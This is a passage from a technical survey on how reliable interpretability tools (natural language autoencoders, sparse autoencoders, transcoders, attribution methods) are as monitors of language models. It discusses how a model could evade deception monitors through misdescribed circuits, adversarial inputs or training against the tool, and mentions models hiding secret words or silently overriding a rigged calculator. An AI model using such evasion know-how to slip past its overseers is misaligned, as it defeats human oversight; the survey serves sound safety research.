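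This is indirect evidence, because nobody knows the true circuits in GPT-2. A lookup table is also unusually easy to learn when there are only 16 inputs. But intermediate steps are often what a safety researcher most wants to see. If a model detects that it is being tested and then changes its answer, a graph that runs straight from the prompt to the answer would leave out the evidence of that decision.

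Olah suggests adding a penalty to make the transcoder respond to small input changes as the original does:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

Each J is a Jacobian, a matrix showing how much each output changes with each input. Near p, the original's Jacobian for the first three positions has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the Jacobian for the memorised entry contains only ones. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorised entry but left some of the other entries slightly distorted. Olah doubts that a perfect match would be desirable in a real model, where superposition makes the Jacobian messier. He presents the note as preliminary.

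### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder uses ordinary text in place of an SAE's dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a system with two language models, both derived from the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one word in a fixed prompt and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor reads only the description and predicts the activation. Training minimises

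E‖h − R(z)‖²

where z is the description that the verbalizer writes for h, and R(z) is the reconstructor's prediction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

This loss doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. Before the main training, the researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read text snippets and guess what a language model would be attending to at the end of each. They trained both models on these guesses, then added a penalty that kept the verbalizer's writing from drifting too far. Without the warm start on Claude's guesses, some early runs produced garbled text even as their FVE rose.

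The finished autoencoders for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. By the earlier formula, the error vector was still about 45% to 63% as long as the centred activation. The explanations contained many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, one explanation wrongly listed a particular chronicle as mentioned in the text. For Claude Opus 4.6, the text supported 64% of claims about themes, but only 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about other details.

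Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from an explanation hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which suggests that training should discourage false claims. However, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that in three open models, an index of unsupported claims and writing faults rose with the fraction of variance explained (FVE), with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. It also reports that for each of four autoencoders released by Anthropic, more than 75% of the claims were either unsupported or contradicted by the source text.

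A language model that read only these explanations could still answer questions about the source text, such as its topic or tense, with 79% to 86% accuracy. A false name can help the reconstructor if it suggests the right kind of text, and training rewards false names that do this.

Some true and informative claims earn no reward. Lek and colleagues give an example in which an activation of length 1 is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, so the description does not lower the reconstructor's expected squared error. Their alternative, which models the whole range of activations compatible with a description, reduced the growth in false claims while keeping much of the gain in useful information.

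### Readings that other evidence supports

Independent checks have supported several explanations. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a rhyming couplet about someone who grabbed a carrot, the explanation at the end of the first line already mentioned "rabbit", the word that would end the second. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the explanation to refer to a mouse, rebuilt activations from the original and edited explanations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model switched to a rhyme with "mouse" or "house".

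In another case, an early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the responses had not.

In one test, the model had a calculator rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, and the explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand. An attribution graph built from SAE features supported this reading, although such a graph is also an approximation.

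*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word. The researchers applied an autoencoder to the difference between each model's activations and those of its original version, and recovered the word for most of the models. In all these cases, support for the explanations came from the model's behaviour, its training data, another tool or a secret that researchers had planted, rather than from the reconstruction score.

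### Starting from false explanations

In 2026, researchers tested how much the final explanations depend on Claude's initial guesses. They trained autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's code, changing only the guesses. In one version, every guess ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely within the first 100 of about 780 steps, so training can discard useless text.

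In a more revealing test, Claude was asked to make every statement false. Another Claude model then judged, on 1,000 new snippets, what share of the autoencoders' claims were plausible, meaning true of the source text.

| | Normal guesses | False guesses |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
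| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The version that started from false statements eventually reconstructed almost as well as the normal version, but more than 99% of its claims were still implausible. The normal version's claims became less plausible as its reconstruction improved.

A few accurate words might explain much of this. Even when asked to write only falsehoods, Claude usually quoted the last word of the snippet correctly. Another autoencoder, trained only on the part of each guess that described the end of the text, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false statements might also vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn to decode.

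*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found such private codes in artificial tasks where the truth of every claim was known. In all five standard training runs, the reconstructor came to depend on false wording. A separately trained reconstructor mostly did not, which suggests that the original pair had developed its own convention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in their autoencoders. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French barely reduced FVE.

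Dingeto also changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in explanations from a released Qwen autoencoder. Only about 2% of the changes noticeably worsened the reconstruction. That figure is a lower bound, because the test often missed information known to be in the activation. But paraphrasing the explanations did little harm, while masking their content words ruined the reconstruction, so the reconstruction score seems to depend mostly on the gist.

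The replication on false guesses used one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as Anthropic used. Even its normal autoencoder was much less accurate than the one for Claude Opus 4.6, so the results may not carry over to larger models. Yet the Opus autoencoder's FVE was only 0.61, lower than that of either Qwen version. Different judges scored the claims, but the accuracy gap is large enough that FVE looks like a poor way to choose between autoencoders.

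### Identifying an activation without explaining it

An explanation can be wrong about what the model does with an activation even if every claim it makes about the source text is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give the example of an explanation that says an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" and reflects the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to identify the activation from the list of words alone. If so, the claim about softening bad news adds nothing to the reconstruction score, and an explanation with a false claim about the activation's purpose could score just as well.

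They contrast this with an earlier experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model seemed to represent Texas before answering "Austin". When researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento". Unlike a reconstruction score, this explanation predicted what would happen if the activation changed, and testing the original model could have proved it wrong.

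Šekrst and Geld make a conceptual argument and report no new measurements. The rabbit experiment partly answers their argument, since editing the explanation changed the model's behaviour. They reply that this shows only that the words pick out an activation with a causal role. Further experiments are needed to determine whether the explanation describes that role correctly.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations help predict behaviour. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function whose parameters were called "max" and "min", but almost never did so when they were renamed "a" and "b". The researchers collected many such cases and asked an AI agent to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. The agent did no better with access to natural language autoencoders, SAEs or a model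 trained to answer questions about activations than it did by reading the transcript alone.

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's text explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. Karvonen and colleagues did not let the agent intervene on the model, so the tools might still be useful for suggesting hypotheses to test later. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) similarly found that better reconstruction of activations did not necessarily mean better reconstruction of behaviour.

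### A wrong report and an incomplete one

Reconstruction error can show readers where an explanation is incomplete. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's refusal of a scrambled request for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so readers could see that the graph did not explain the refusal. An explanation that reconstructs well but describes the wrong mechanism gives little or no such warning. The memorised entry in Olah's toy model left no error on the repeated input, and the false explanations for Qwen had almost the same FVE as the normal ones.

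A search that finds no deception circuit is therefore less reassuring than its coverage suggests. The earlier calculation, in which 90% coverage lowered the chance of a deception circuit from 10% to about 1%, assumed that the tool correctly described everything it covered. If the tool instead misdescribed half of the deception circuits it covered as harmless, the chance would fall only to about 6%. A model could then escape detection without moving any computation into the part the tool omits. None of these experiments shows a model doing this, because the tools made these mistakes on models that were not being trained to evade them.

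Reducing the error term means an explanation leaves less out, but it does not necessarily correct a false explanation. Correcting one requires testing a prediction that could fail when researchers change the original model. Such tests are easiest for behaviour that researchers can observe, such as a rhyme or an answer about a state capital. If the explanation concerns a hidden motive in a deployed model, they may not know what result would prove it wrong.

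## Average accuracy and worst-case accuracy

FVE, loss recovery and most faithfulness scores are averages. A defender also needs to know how badly a tool can fail, because an attacker can search for the inputs on which the tool does worst.

### Two kinds of error

Let err(x) be a tool's error on an input x, such as ‖h − ĥ‖². For a distribution D of inputs and a set X of allowed inputs,

average error = E_{x∼D}[err(x)]

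worst-case error = max_{x∈X} err(x)

Suppose a monitor misses deception on only one input in a million. Its average error rate is 0.0001%, but in the worst case it fails completely. A test on 10,000 random inputs would miss that input about 99% of the time. An attacker doesn't have to sample at random, so if they can search for the input efficiently, its rarity offers little protection. The published circuits that failed on prompts about a kiss or a necklace showed the same gap between average and worst-case inputs.

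If X contains every possible text, almost any tool will fail somewhere. Researchers therefore usually look at small changes to ordinary inputs. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, define the local adversarial risk as

E_{x∼D}[max_{x′∈N(x)} err(x′)]

where N(x) is a neighbourhood of x, such as its close paraphrases. This is an average over inputs of the worst error near each one.

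A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the average error but not of the maximum error, because there are too many inputs to try them all. A search for bad inputs gives only a lower bound on the maximum, since it may miss worse ones. Uesato and colleagues retested several published defences for image classifiers with a stronger search. One defence had kept 75% accuracy under the attack in its original evaluation but fell to 0% under the new search.

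An upper bound requires a proof. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of neural networks with built-in guarantees, describes a certificate as a guarantee that no perturbation below a stated size can change the output by more than a set tolerance. One way to get a certificate is to bound the network's Lipschitz constant L, the most by which it can amplify a change in its input. If L is 5, an input change of length 0.1 cannot change the output by more than 0.5.

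### Random and chosen interference

Superposition makes the gap between average and worst case especially wide. If an activation h is a sum of features with strengths a_i and unit directions v_i, a linear readout of feature j gives

v_j·h = a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (v_j·v_i)

The sum is interference from the other features. Suppose an activation has 4,096 dimensions and every other feature overlaps with v_j by +1/64 or −1/64, which is about the typical overlap between random directions in that space. Feature j is absent, and 100 others are active with strength 1. If the signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the interference has a standard deviation of √100/64, or about 0.16. A detector that ignores readings below 0.5 will rarely raise a false alarm.

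An attacker who can choose which features are active will pick those with positive overlaps. The interference then adds up to 100/64, or about 1.56, and 33 such features are enough to pass the threshold. Features with negative overlaps could also hide an active feature.

The mathematics of sparse coding has the same division between average and worst-case accuracy. If no two directions overlap by more than μ, then K active features of strength 1 cannot produce more than Kμ of interference, however they are chosen. In the example, this guarantees interference below 0.5 only when fewer than 32 features are active. Guarantees that cover every signal generally allow only up to around the square root of the number of dimensions in active features. *Probabilistic Recovery Guarantees for Sparsely Corrupted Signals* (2012) explains that allowing more typically requires randomness in the dictionary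 or the signal.

Mixon, Bajwa and Calderbank (2011), in *Frame Coherence and Sparse Signal Processing*, studied one-step thresholding, which compares each readout with a threshold much as an SAE encoder does. It can handle many more active entries, but the guarantees cover only most sets of active entries, so an attacker could choose one of the exceptions. Some sparse-coding guarantees do cover chosen perturbations, such as the certificate in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* (2020), but that certificate applies only when inactive entries are far enough from switching on, relative to the size of the perturbation.

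Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition is at least part of the reason for adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that make a network give the wrong answer. Networks can learn negative biases that suppress ordinary interference between features. An attacker can coordinate many small activations to overwhelm the bias, then exploit the resulting errors again in the next layer.

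The toy models stored up to 100 features in 20 dimensions. Models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and training on adversarial examples reduced superposition. The evidence for ResNet18, an image classifier, is indirect because nobody can set the amount of superposition in a real model. SAEs reconstructed adversarially trained versions of ResNet18 more accurately, as one would expect if those versions had less superposition. In the network's later layers, adversarial images also activated two to four times as many SAE features as clean images.

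*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested the mechanism more directly. In its artificial task, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples against a network with as many dimensions as classes. In image classifiers with ten classes, interference predicted the pattern of successful attacks well when the last layer had two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89), but poorly when it had ten (0.16). Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so superposition is sufficient for this fragility but not necessary.

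Interference can mislead the model, the interpretability tool or both. If it misleads both in the same way, the tool's reading still correctly describes what the model will do. The dangerous case is an input that changes the reading but not how the model uses the concept. This is possible because an SAE has its own directions and thresholds, which may not match those of the model's later layers.

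### SAE readings under small changes to a prompt

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) looked for such inputs in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They took prompts from four datasets, including harmful requests and news headlines, and replaced or appended a single token. In some tests they tried to change as many of the most active SAE entries as possible, or to make them resemble those of an unrelated text. In others they tried to switch one chosen entry on or off.

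Changing a single token was often enough to alter most of the most active entries, leaving only about 20–30% the same as before. When Li and colleagues tried to match the entries of an unrelated text, they could nearly double the overlap. When they targeted individual entries, they could switch more than 60% of them on or off, and they could switch off about 90% of those that were active. They mostly failed when they tried to switch on the least active entries, many of which were probably dead, meaning that no input activates them.

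They also tried ordinary synonyms, without searching for harmful ones. Replacing one word this way preserved 66–73% of the most active entries on average, and it never changed the status of the individual entries they had selected. Both tests changed one token, so the results are directly comparable. A typical change lost about 30% of the entries, while a change chosen to be harmful lost 70–80%.

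To check whether the model's state had changed, Li and colleagues trained linear probes on its raw activations to detect a broad concept in each dataset, such as whether a request was harmful. After the one-token changes, the probes missed the concept at most 4.5 percentage points more often, and only 0.8 points more often for harmful requests to Gemma-2-9B. The concept was therefore still in the activations, and much of the instability came from the SAE. However, the search did not target the probes, so this result does not show that probes are hard to fool. Each probe also tested for only one concept, so other parts of the model's state may have changed.

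Ordinary paraphrases can also turn off rare features. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often an active feature stayed active when the text was paraphrased. Raising the number of features allowed to be active from 32 to 128 cut the reconstruction error by about a third in the largest dictionary. But across dictionary sizes, the chance that a rare feature stayed active after a paraphrase fell from 64.5% to 49.7%.

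Rare features, meaning those active on 0.5–5% of activations, drop out because they often score only just above the TopK cutoff. Features closest to the cutoff disappeared in 94% of cases, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. Training the SAE to keep active features ranked above their nearest competitors raised the survival rate of rare features by 8.8 percentage points, with little change in reconstruction. Huang and colleagues excluded even rarer features from these averages because they had too little data, and a feature for deception could easily be among those excluded.

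### Bounds on SAEs and transcoders

Searches and paraphrase tests cannot rule out larger errors than the ones they find. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) also used formal verification to compute an upper bound on the error. They studied SAEs for five models and transcoders for four of them, using sentences from Wikipedia. In each sentence they chose the word with the most dictionary senses, which makes the test harder, and paraphrased the text before it in three ways. The mildest replaced one word with a synonym, the next replaced every content word, and the last had a language model rephrase the whole sentence.

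They recorded the activation at the chosen word for each paraphrase and drew a box around the results, using the lowest and highest value in each coordinate. They then searched the box for the activation whose 20 strongest features had the least in common with the original 20. The overlap between two sets of features A and B is the Jaccard index,

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

so two sets of 20 that share s features score s/(40 − s). The table gives the overlap in each tool's worst layer.

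| Model and tool | One synonym | All content words | Full rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SAE | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SAE | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B, SAE | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 1B, transcoder | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, SAE | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
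| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

For the GPT-2 SAE, the most fragile tool in the study, 0.27 means that eight or nine of the 20 features remained, and 0.05 means about two. The other tools kept roughly 11 to 16 features after one synonym swap and 4 to 11 after a full rephrasing.

These overlaps are between boxes, which may contain points that no actual sentence produces. If one paraphrase gives the activation (0, 0) and another gives (1, 1), the box also contains (0, 1), even if no sentence does. In the paper's opening example, a request about how to "culture" a sample, the box was built from harmless swaps such as "somebody" for "someone". The search found a point in that box that removed all four biology-related features from the top eight, but the paper does not show that any paraphrase reaches that point. Real paraphrases may therefore be less damaging than the table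 suggests, although Li and colleagues found large changes with real text.

Stable features are not enough either. An SAE that always activated the same harmless features would have a perfect overlap and be useless. Ladner and Althoff therefore also require the tool to match the model throughout the box. For a set H of activations, they call an SAE or transcoder (TC) δ-equivalent to the model if, for every h in H,

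‖h − SAE(h)‖∞ ≤ δ, or for a transcoder ‖MLP(h) − TC(h)‖∞ ≤ δ

The symbol ‖·‖∞ means the largest absolute value of any coordinate. For an SAE, the definition requires every coordinate of the error term to be at most δ in absolute value everywhere in the set. A smaller δ gives a stronger guarantee.

Nobody can compute the smallest valid δ exactly for tools of this size, so Ladner and Althoff trap it between two bounds. A search for the largest error in the box gives the lower one. For the upper one, a verifier passes the whole box through the network at once. If each coordinate of h can vary by ε, an encoder entry with weights w and bias b receives an input between

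w·h + b − ε Σ|w_i| and w·h + b + ε Σ|w_i|

With w = (1, −2), h = (1, 0), b = 0 and ε = 0.1, the range is 0.7 to 1.3. At each nonlinear step, the verifier replaces the exact set of possible outputs with a simpler, slightly larger set that contains it. If the final set of errors fits within ±δ, the bound is proved. The verifier then tries other values of δ to find the smallest it can prove. Because the sets are larger than the exact ones, the certified δ is always valid but may be higher than necessary.

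In layer 1 of GPT-2, the verifier certified a δ below 1 for the SAE, comparable to how far adversarial inputs moved the residual stream. Both the lower and upper bounds rose in later layers, so loose proofs do not explain the worse results there. The gap between the bounds was wider for the Gemma and Llama SAEs. Their JumpReLU and TopK activations can switch an entry on or off abruptly, which is hard to bound tightly.

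### Training an SAE for the worst case

Ladner and Althoff then retrained the GPT-2 SAE at layer 6 with an extra penalty on the size of the verifier's error set. This verification-aware training reduced the certified error by about 90% and made the SAE sparser, with about 14 active features instead of 74. Across GPT-2's layers, training only on bad points found by search did not keep the error comparably small.

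The bound was still large after a 90% reduction. In one set of runs, the median certified error after retraining was about 50 in the worst coordinate, whereas the paraphrases typically moved no coordinate by more than about 0.7 from the centre of the box. The retraining that lowered the bound also raised the SAE's median certified error from about 11 to 30 when the box allowed changes of only ±0.01. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) describes the same trade-off in classifiers, where training for worst-case inputs tends to lower accuracy on ordinary ones.

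For feature overlap, the two bounds are reversed. The search gives an upper bound on the minimum overlap, and the verifier gives a lower bound. A top-20 feature is certain to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 other features can reach its lowest possible value in the box. Even after retraining, the verifier could guarantee this for only two or three of the 20, though the others might stay too.

Ladner and Althoff attribute much of this instability to the model. GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction on 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases, and if the model's computation changes, a faithful tool should give a different reading. This is fair, but it does not settle how much of the instability comes from the model. The prediction stayed the same on the other 79%, and the most likely next word can change without any change in how the model represents the chosen word. The probe test by Li and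 colleagues better separates the model's instability from the tool's, though it covers only a few concepts.

Each certificate also covers only one layer. Certifying a whole model would require proving that every possible output of one layer falls inside the next layer's box, and at layer 6 the boxes were still about five times too small. Ladner and Althoff add that even a faithful SAE can be incomplete if it has too few features to represent an unsafe feature.

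### Putting the SAE inside the model

An SAE can make a model harder to attack even though the SAE's own readings are easy to disturb. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) inserted SAEs into six Gemma, Llama and Mistral models. At one layer, they replaced the activation h with the reconstruction ĥ, so later layers no longer received the error term. They tested the models with two automated methods for writing jailbreaks.

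Jailbreaks transferred less well between models with SAEs. The median success rate for a jailbreak written for one model and used on another fell from 8.75% to 2.65% with one method, and from 15.25% to 5.35% with the other. Jailbreaks written for the model under attack also succeeded less often, with medians falling from 55% to 19% and from 19% to 10%.

Sparser SAEs gave more protection. In Gemma-2-9B, jailbreaks written for unmodified models succeeded 21.2% of the time when the inserted SAE had about 310 active entries and 0.9% when it had 11. But inserting an SAE very early in the model made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests that contained no jailbreak. On existing collections of jailbreak prompts, the measured benefit depended on the classifier used to score the answers. The average success rate fell from 23% to 16% with one classifier, but only from 45% to 41% with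 another.

These results do not contradict those of Li and colleagues, because Saiyed and colleagues measured the model's behaviour, not the stability of the SAE's readings. One possible explanation is that jailbreaks work partly through the error term. If so, a monitor that reads SAE features in an unmodified model would miss part of the attack. Another is that jailbreaks are fragile, so any substantial disturbance breaks them. A control that disturbed the activations by the same amount in other directions would help distinguish these explanations.

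### From changed inputs to changed weights

All these tests keep the model's weights θ fixed and measure how large err(x; θ) can become when someone chooses x. Training against a tool changes θ, and a low maximum error for the old weights doesn't limit the error for the new ones.

An SAE certificate remains valid when the model's weights change, but only in a narrow sense. The condition ‖h − SAE(h)‖∞ ≤ δ does not depend on those weights, so it holds for any activation h in the box, whichever model produced it. A transcoder certificate compares the transcoder with one particular MLP, so it no longer applies if that MLP changes. With either certificate, training can move activations out of the box or change how later layers use the error term for activations still inside it. With δ = 1 and 768 dimensions, the error vector can have a length of up to √768, or about 28, and later weights can amplify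 any signal it contains.

Small weight changes that are not aimed at the tool are easier to handle. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) treats removing some of a model's weights as a perturbation of the activations fed to a fixed SAE. If the SAE has Lipschitz constant L, its output changes by at most L times the size of the perturbation. When a model is trained against the tool, the perturbation can be large, and the training selects its direction. Researchers have already trained models so that the explanations change while the predictions barely do.

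Fragility to inputs is therefore more informative about this threat than robustness is. The one-token changes produced activations in which a probe could still find the concept, but most of the SAE's strongest entries were different. Such activations exist under the present weights, which gives limited support to premise 3, that safety-relevant computation could run where the tool does not capture it. The support is limited because a model would have to produce these activations on ordinary inputs, for as long as the computation lasted, without losing much performance. If a tool is robust, a model cannot evade it with small changes to the activations. Larger changes are more likely to harm performance or show up in other checks, but they may do neither.

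A developer can at least repeat the tests on the finished model instead of relying on results from before training. This is practical for models the size of GPT-2, since Ladner and Althoff needed a median of about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop.

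## What input attribution methods have shown

Input attribution methods score how much each part of an input mattered to a model's output. For an image classifier, the parts are pixels, and the scores form a picture called a saliency map. These methods are older than SAEs, and researchers have tested them since at least 2019 by changing the input and by changing the model's weights.

The simplest method takes the gradient ∇f(x), which gives the rate at which the output f changes with each input. Attribution patching applies the same idea to activations. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x̄, such as a black image:

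IG_j = (x_j − x̄_j) ∫₀¹ ∂_j f(x̄ + t(x − x̄)) dt

LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs on inputs near the one being explained. SHAP measures how much the output changes when a feature takes its actual value instead of a value from other examples. It averages this change over the possible sets of other features held at their actual values.

### Directions that the data leave free

Natural images fill only a thin region of the space of possible pixel values, since most combinations of pixels look like static. Training determines a model's outputs inside that region, and therefore how they change along it. Training hardly constrains how the outputs change in directions that lead out of the region, but the gradient also reflects those changes.

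Suppose a model reads two thermometers that always agree, so every example lies on the line x₂ = x₁. Compare

f(x) = x₁ and g(x) = x₁ + c(x₂ − x₁)

The extra term is zero on the line, so f and g are equal there for any c, and no test on the data can distinguish them. But their gradients are ∇f = (1, 0) and ∇g = (1 − c, c). With c = 1, the gradient of g attributes the output entirely to the second thermometer. With c = 3, it is (−2, 3), as if a higher reading on the first thermometer lowered the output.

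Integrated gradients and SHAP have the same problem. At the point (1, 1), integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives the same scores as the gradient. SHAP does too if both readings average zero, because it pairs one thermometer's reading with the other's reading from a different example, which creates points off the line where the data lie. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for data on the diagonal of a square in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*. For a class of functions that are constant on each cell of a grid, SHAP scores at a point on the diagonal give no information about the model's predictions at other points in the data.

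The gradients in the example are correct, because f and g would respond differently if one thermometer broke. But it is a mistake to read them as describing how the model behaves on the data.

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved a general version. Suppose the data lie on a smooth d-dimensional surface in a D-dimensional space. Any smooth function on the surface can be extended to the whole space with freely chosen derivatives in the D − d perpendicular directions. So for any classifier and any target explanation, there is another classifier with the same outputs on the data and a gradient explanation close to the target. If the explanations are rescaled so that no component differs by more than 1, the mean squared difference is at most d/D. For images with 784 pixels that varied in only 20 independent ways, this limit would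 be about 0.026.

The theorem guarantees that such a classifier exists, but not that ordinary training would find it. Anders and colleagues expect ordinary training to leave the perpendicular components "essentially chosen at random", which would explain why saliency maps look noisy. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) likewise reports that accuracy on new data does not by itself align a network's gradients with the data. Several groups have shown that a developer can deliberately train a model so that its explanations look harmless to auditors while its decisions stay nearly the same.

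### Repair by projection

Anders and colleagues propose replacing the explanation ∇f(x) with P∇f(x), where P projects onto the directions in which the data vary. In the thermometer example, P replaces both components of a gradient with their average, so ∇f and ∇g each become (½, ½).

This makes the explanation stable by discarding information. A model that reads only the first thermometer and a model that reads only the second now get the same explanation, although they would behave differently if one thermometer broke. A defender who worries about unusual inputs may need the information that the projection removes. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are collinear, as the two readings are.

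The projection P is also hard to find. For two simple datasets, Anders and colleagues estimated it from each image's nearest neighbours. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the neighbours were too far apart, so the team trained an autoencoder instead, which took about 48 hours on four GPUs. Projected explanations were considerably more stable than ordinary ones, even in models the team had trained to distort explanations.

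### Curvature and smoothing

Changing only the input, and not the model, can also change an explanation. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) tested six attribution methods on 100 images each. They found barely visible changes that made an image's explanation resemble that of an unrelated image. The predicted class never changed, and the network's output typically changed by about 0.001.

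They trace this to curvature. In a network built from ReLUs, the output is piecewise linear, so, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains, the gradient is piecewise constant and jumps where two pieces meet. When the input to a single ReLU rises from −0.01 to 0.01, its output rises by only 0.01 but its gradient jumps from 0 to 1. Dombrowski and colleagues replaced ReLU with a smooth function,

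softplus_β(z) = (1/β) log(1 + e^{βz})

which approaches ReLU as β grows. With β = 1, the same step moves the gradient only from 0.4975 to 0.5025.

For a softplus network, let p and q be two nearby inputs with the same output, and let n be the gradient scaled to length 1. Provided the gradient stays away from zero,

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ_max| d(p, q) ≤ βC d(p, q)

Here d(p, q) is the distance between p and q along the surface of inputs that give the same output, λ_max is the largest curvature of that surface nearby, and C depends on the weights. Halving β halves the final bound. But the bound can be loose, because C may be large and the path along a curved surface can be much longer than the straight line between two similar images.

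The fix is to compute the explanation from a copy of the network with β around 1, while the original network still makes the predictions. This largely recovered the original explanations. Smoothed explanations were also harder to change when the search targeted them directly. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input, worked about as well but needed 10 to 50 times as many passes through the network.

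However, the explanation now describes the smoothed copy. At z = 0, ReLU returns 0 and softplus with β = 1 returns 0.69, and such differences build up over many layers. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) smoothed the image classifier ResNet50 after training. Its explanations became almost impossible to disturb, but the smoothed network's accuracy fell from 77% to 10%, no better than chance. Milder smoothing might do less damage, but researchers cannot tell from stability alone whether the copy still resembles the original.

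### The impossibility theorem

Even a stable score may not answer the question a user has in mind. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores Φ_j add up to the difference between the output and its average over a baseline distribution of inputs X:

Σ_j Φ_j = f(x) − E[f(X)]

An attribution method is linear if a feature's score depends only on that feature's own function whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP both have this property.

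With a single feature, completeness requires the score to equal f(x) − E[f(X)]. If X is uniform between −1 and 1 and x = 0, the models f(x) = x and f(x) = −x both give the feature a score of 0, although raising x raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

The theorem extends this to much richer cases, under two assumptions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around x, with some of the baseline distribution outside the neighbourhood of interest. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with a simple function, made of two linear pieces, everywhere else. Ordinary neural networks satisfy this. For any local behaviour and any score, the class then contains a model that has both. It follows that any rule for telling two local behaviours apart from the score alone satisfies

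specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity and specificity are the rule's worst-case rates of correctly recognising each behaviour. A coin flip does as well.

The theorem therefore means that a score of zero doesn't prove that a model ignores a feature, and a positive score doesn't prove that raising the feature raises the output. The scores might still work on typical trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested ten networks on each of eight datasets. They checked whether the scores could show if the output was sensitive to a feature and in which direction it moved. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every test. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

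The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, because the plain gradient is not complete. It correctly detects sensitivity to small enough changes, and the model's curvature determines how far from x it remains useful. Günther and colleagues proved that if the model could be any differentiable function, its gradient at one point gives no information about its predictions elsewhere, even if the gradient's size is limited. The gradient becomes informative if the rate at which it can change is also limited. A developer could therefore make an explanation more useful by publishing a limit on that rate with it.

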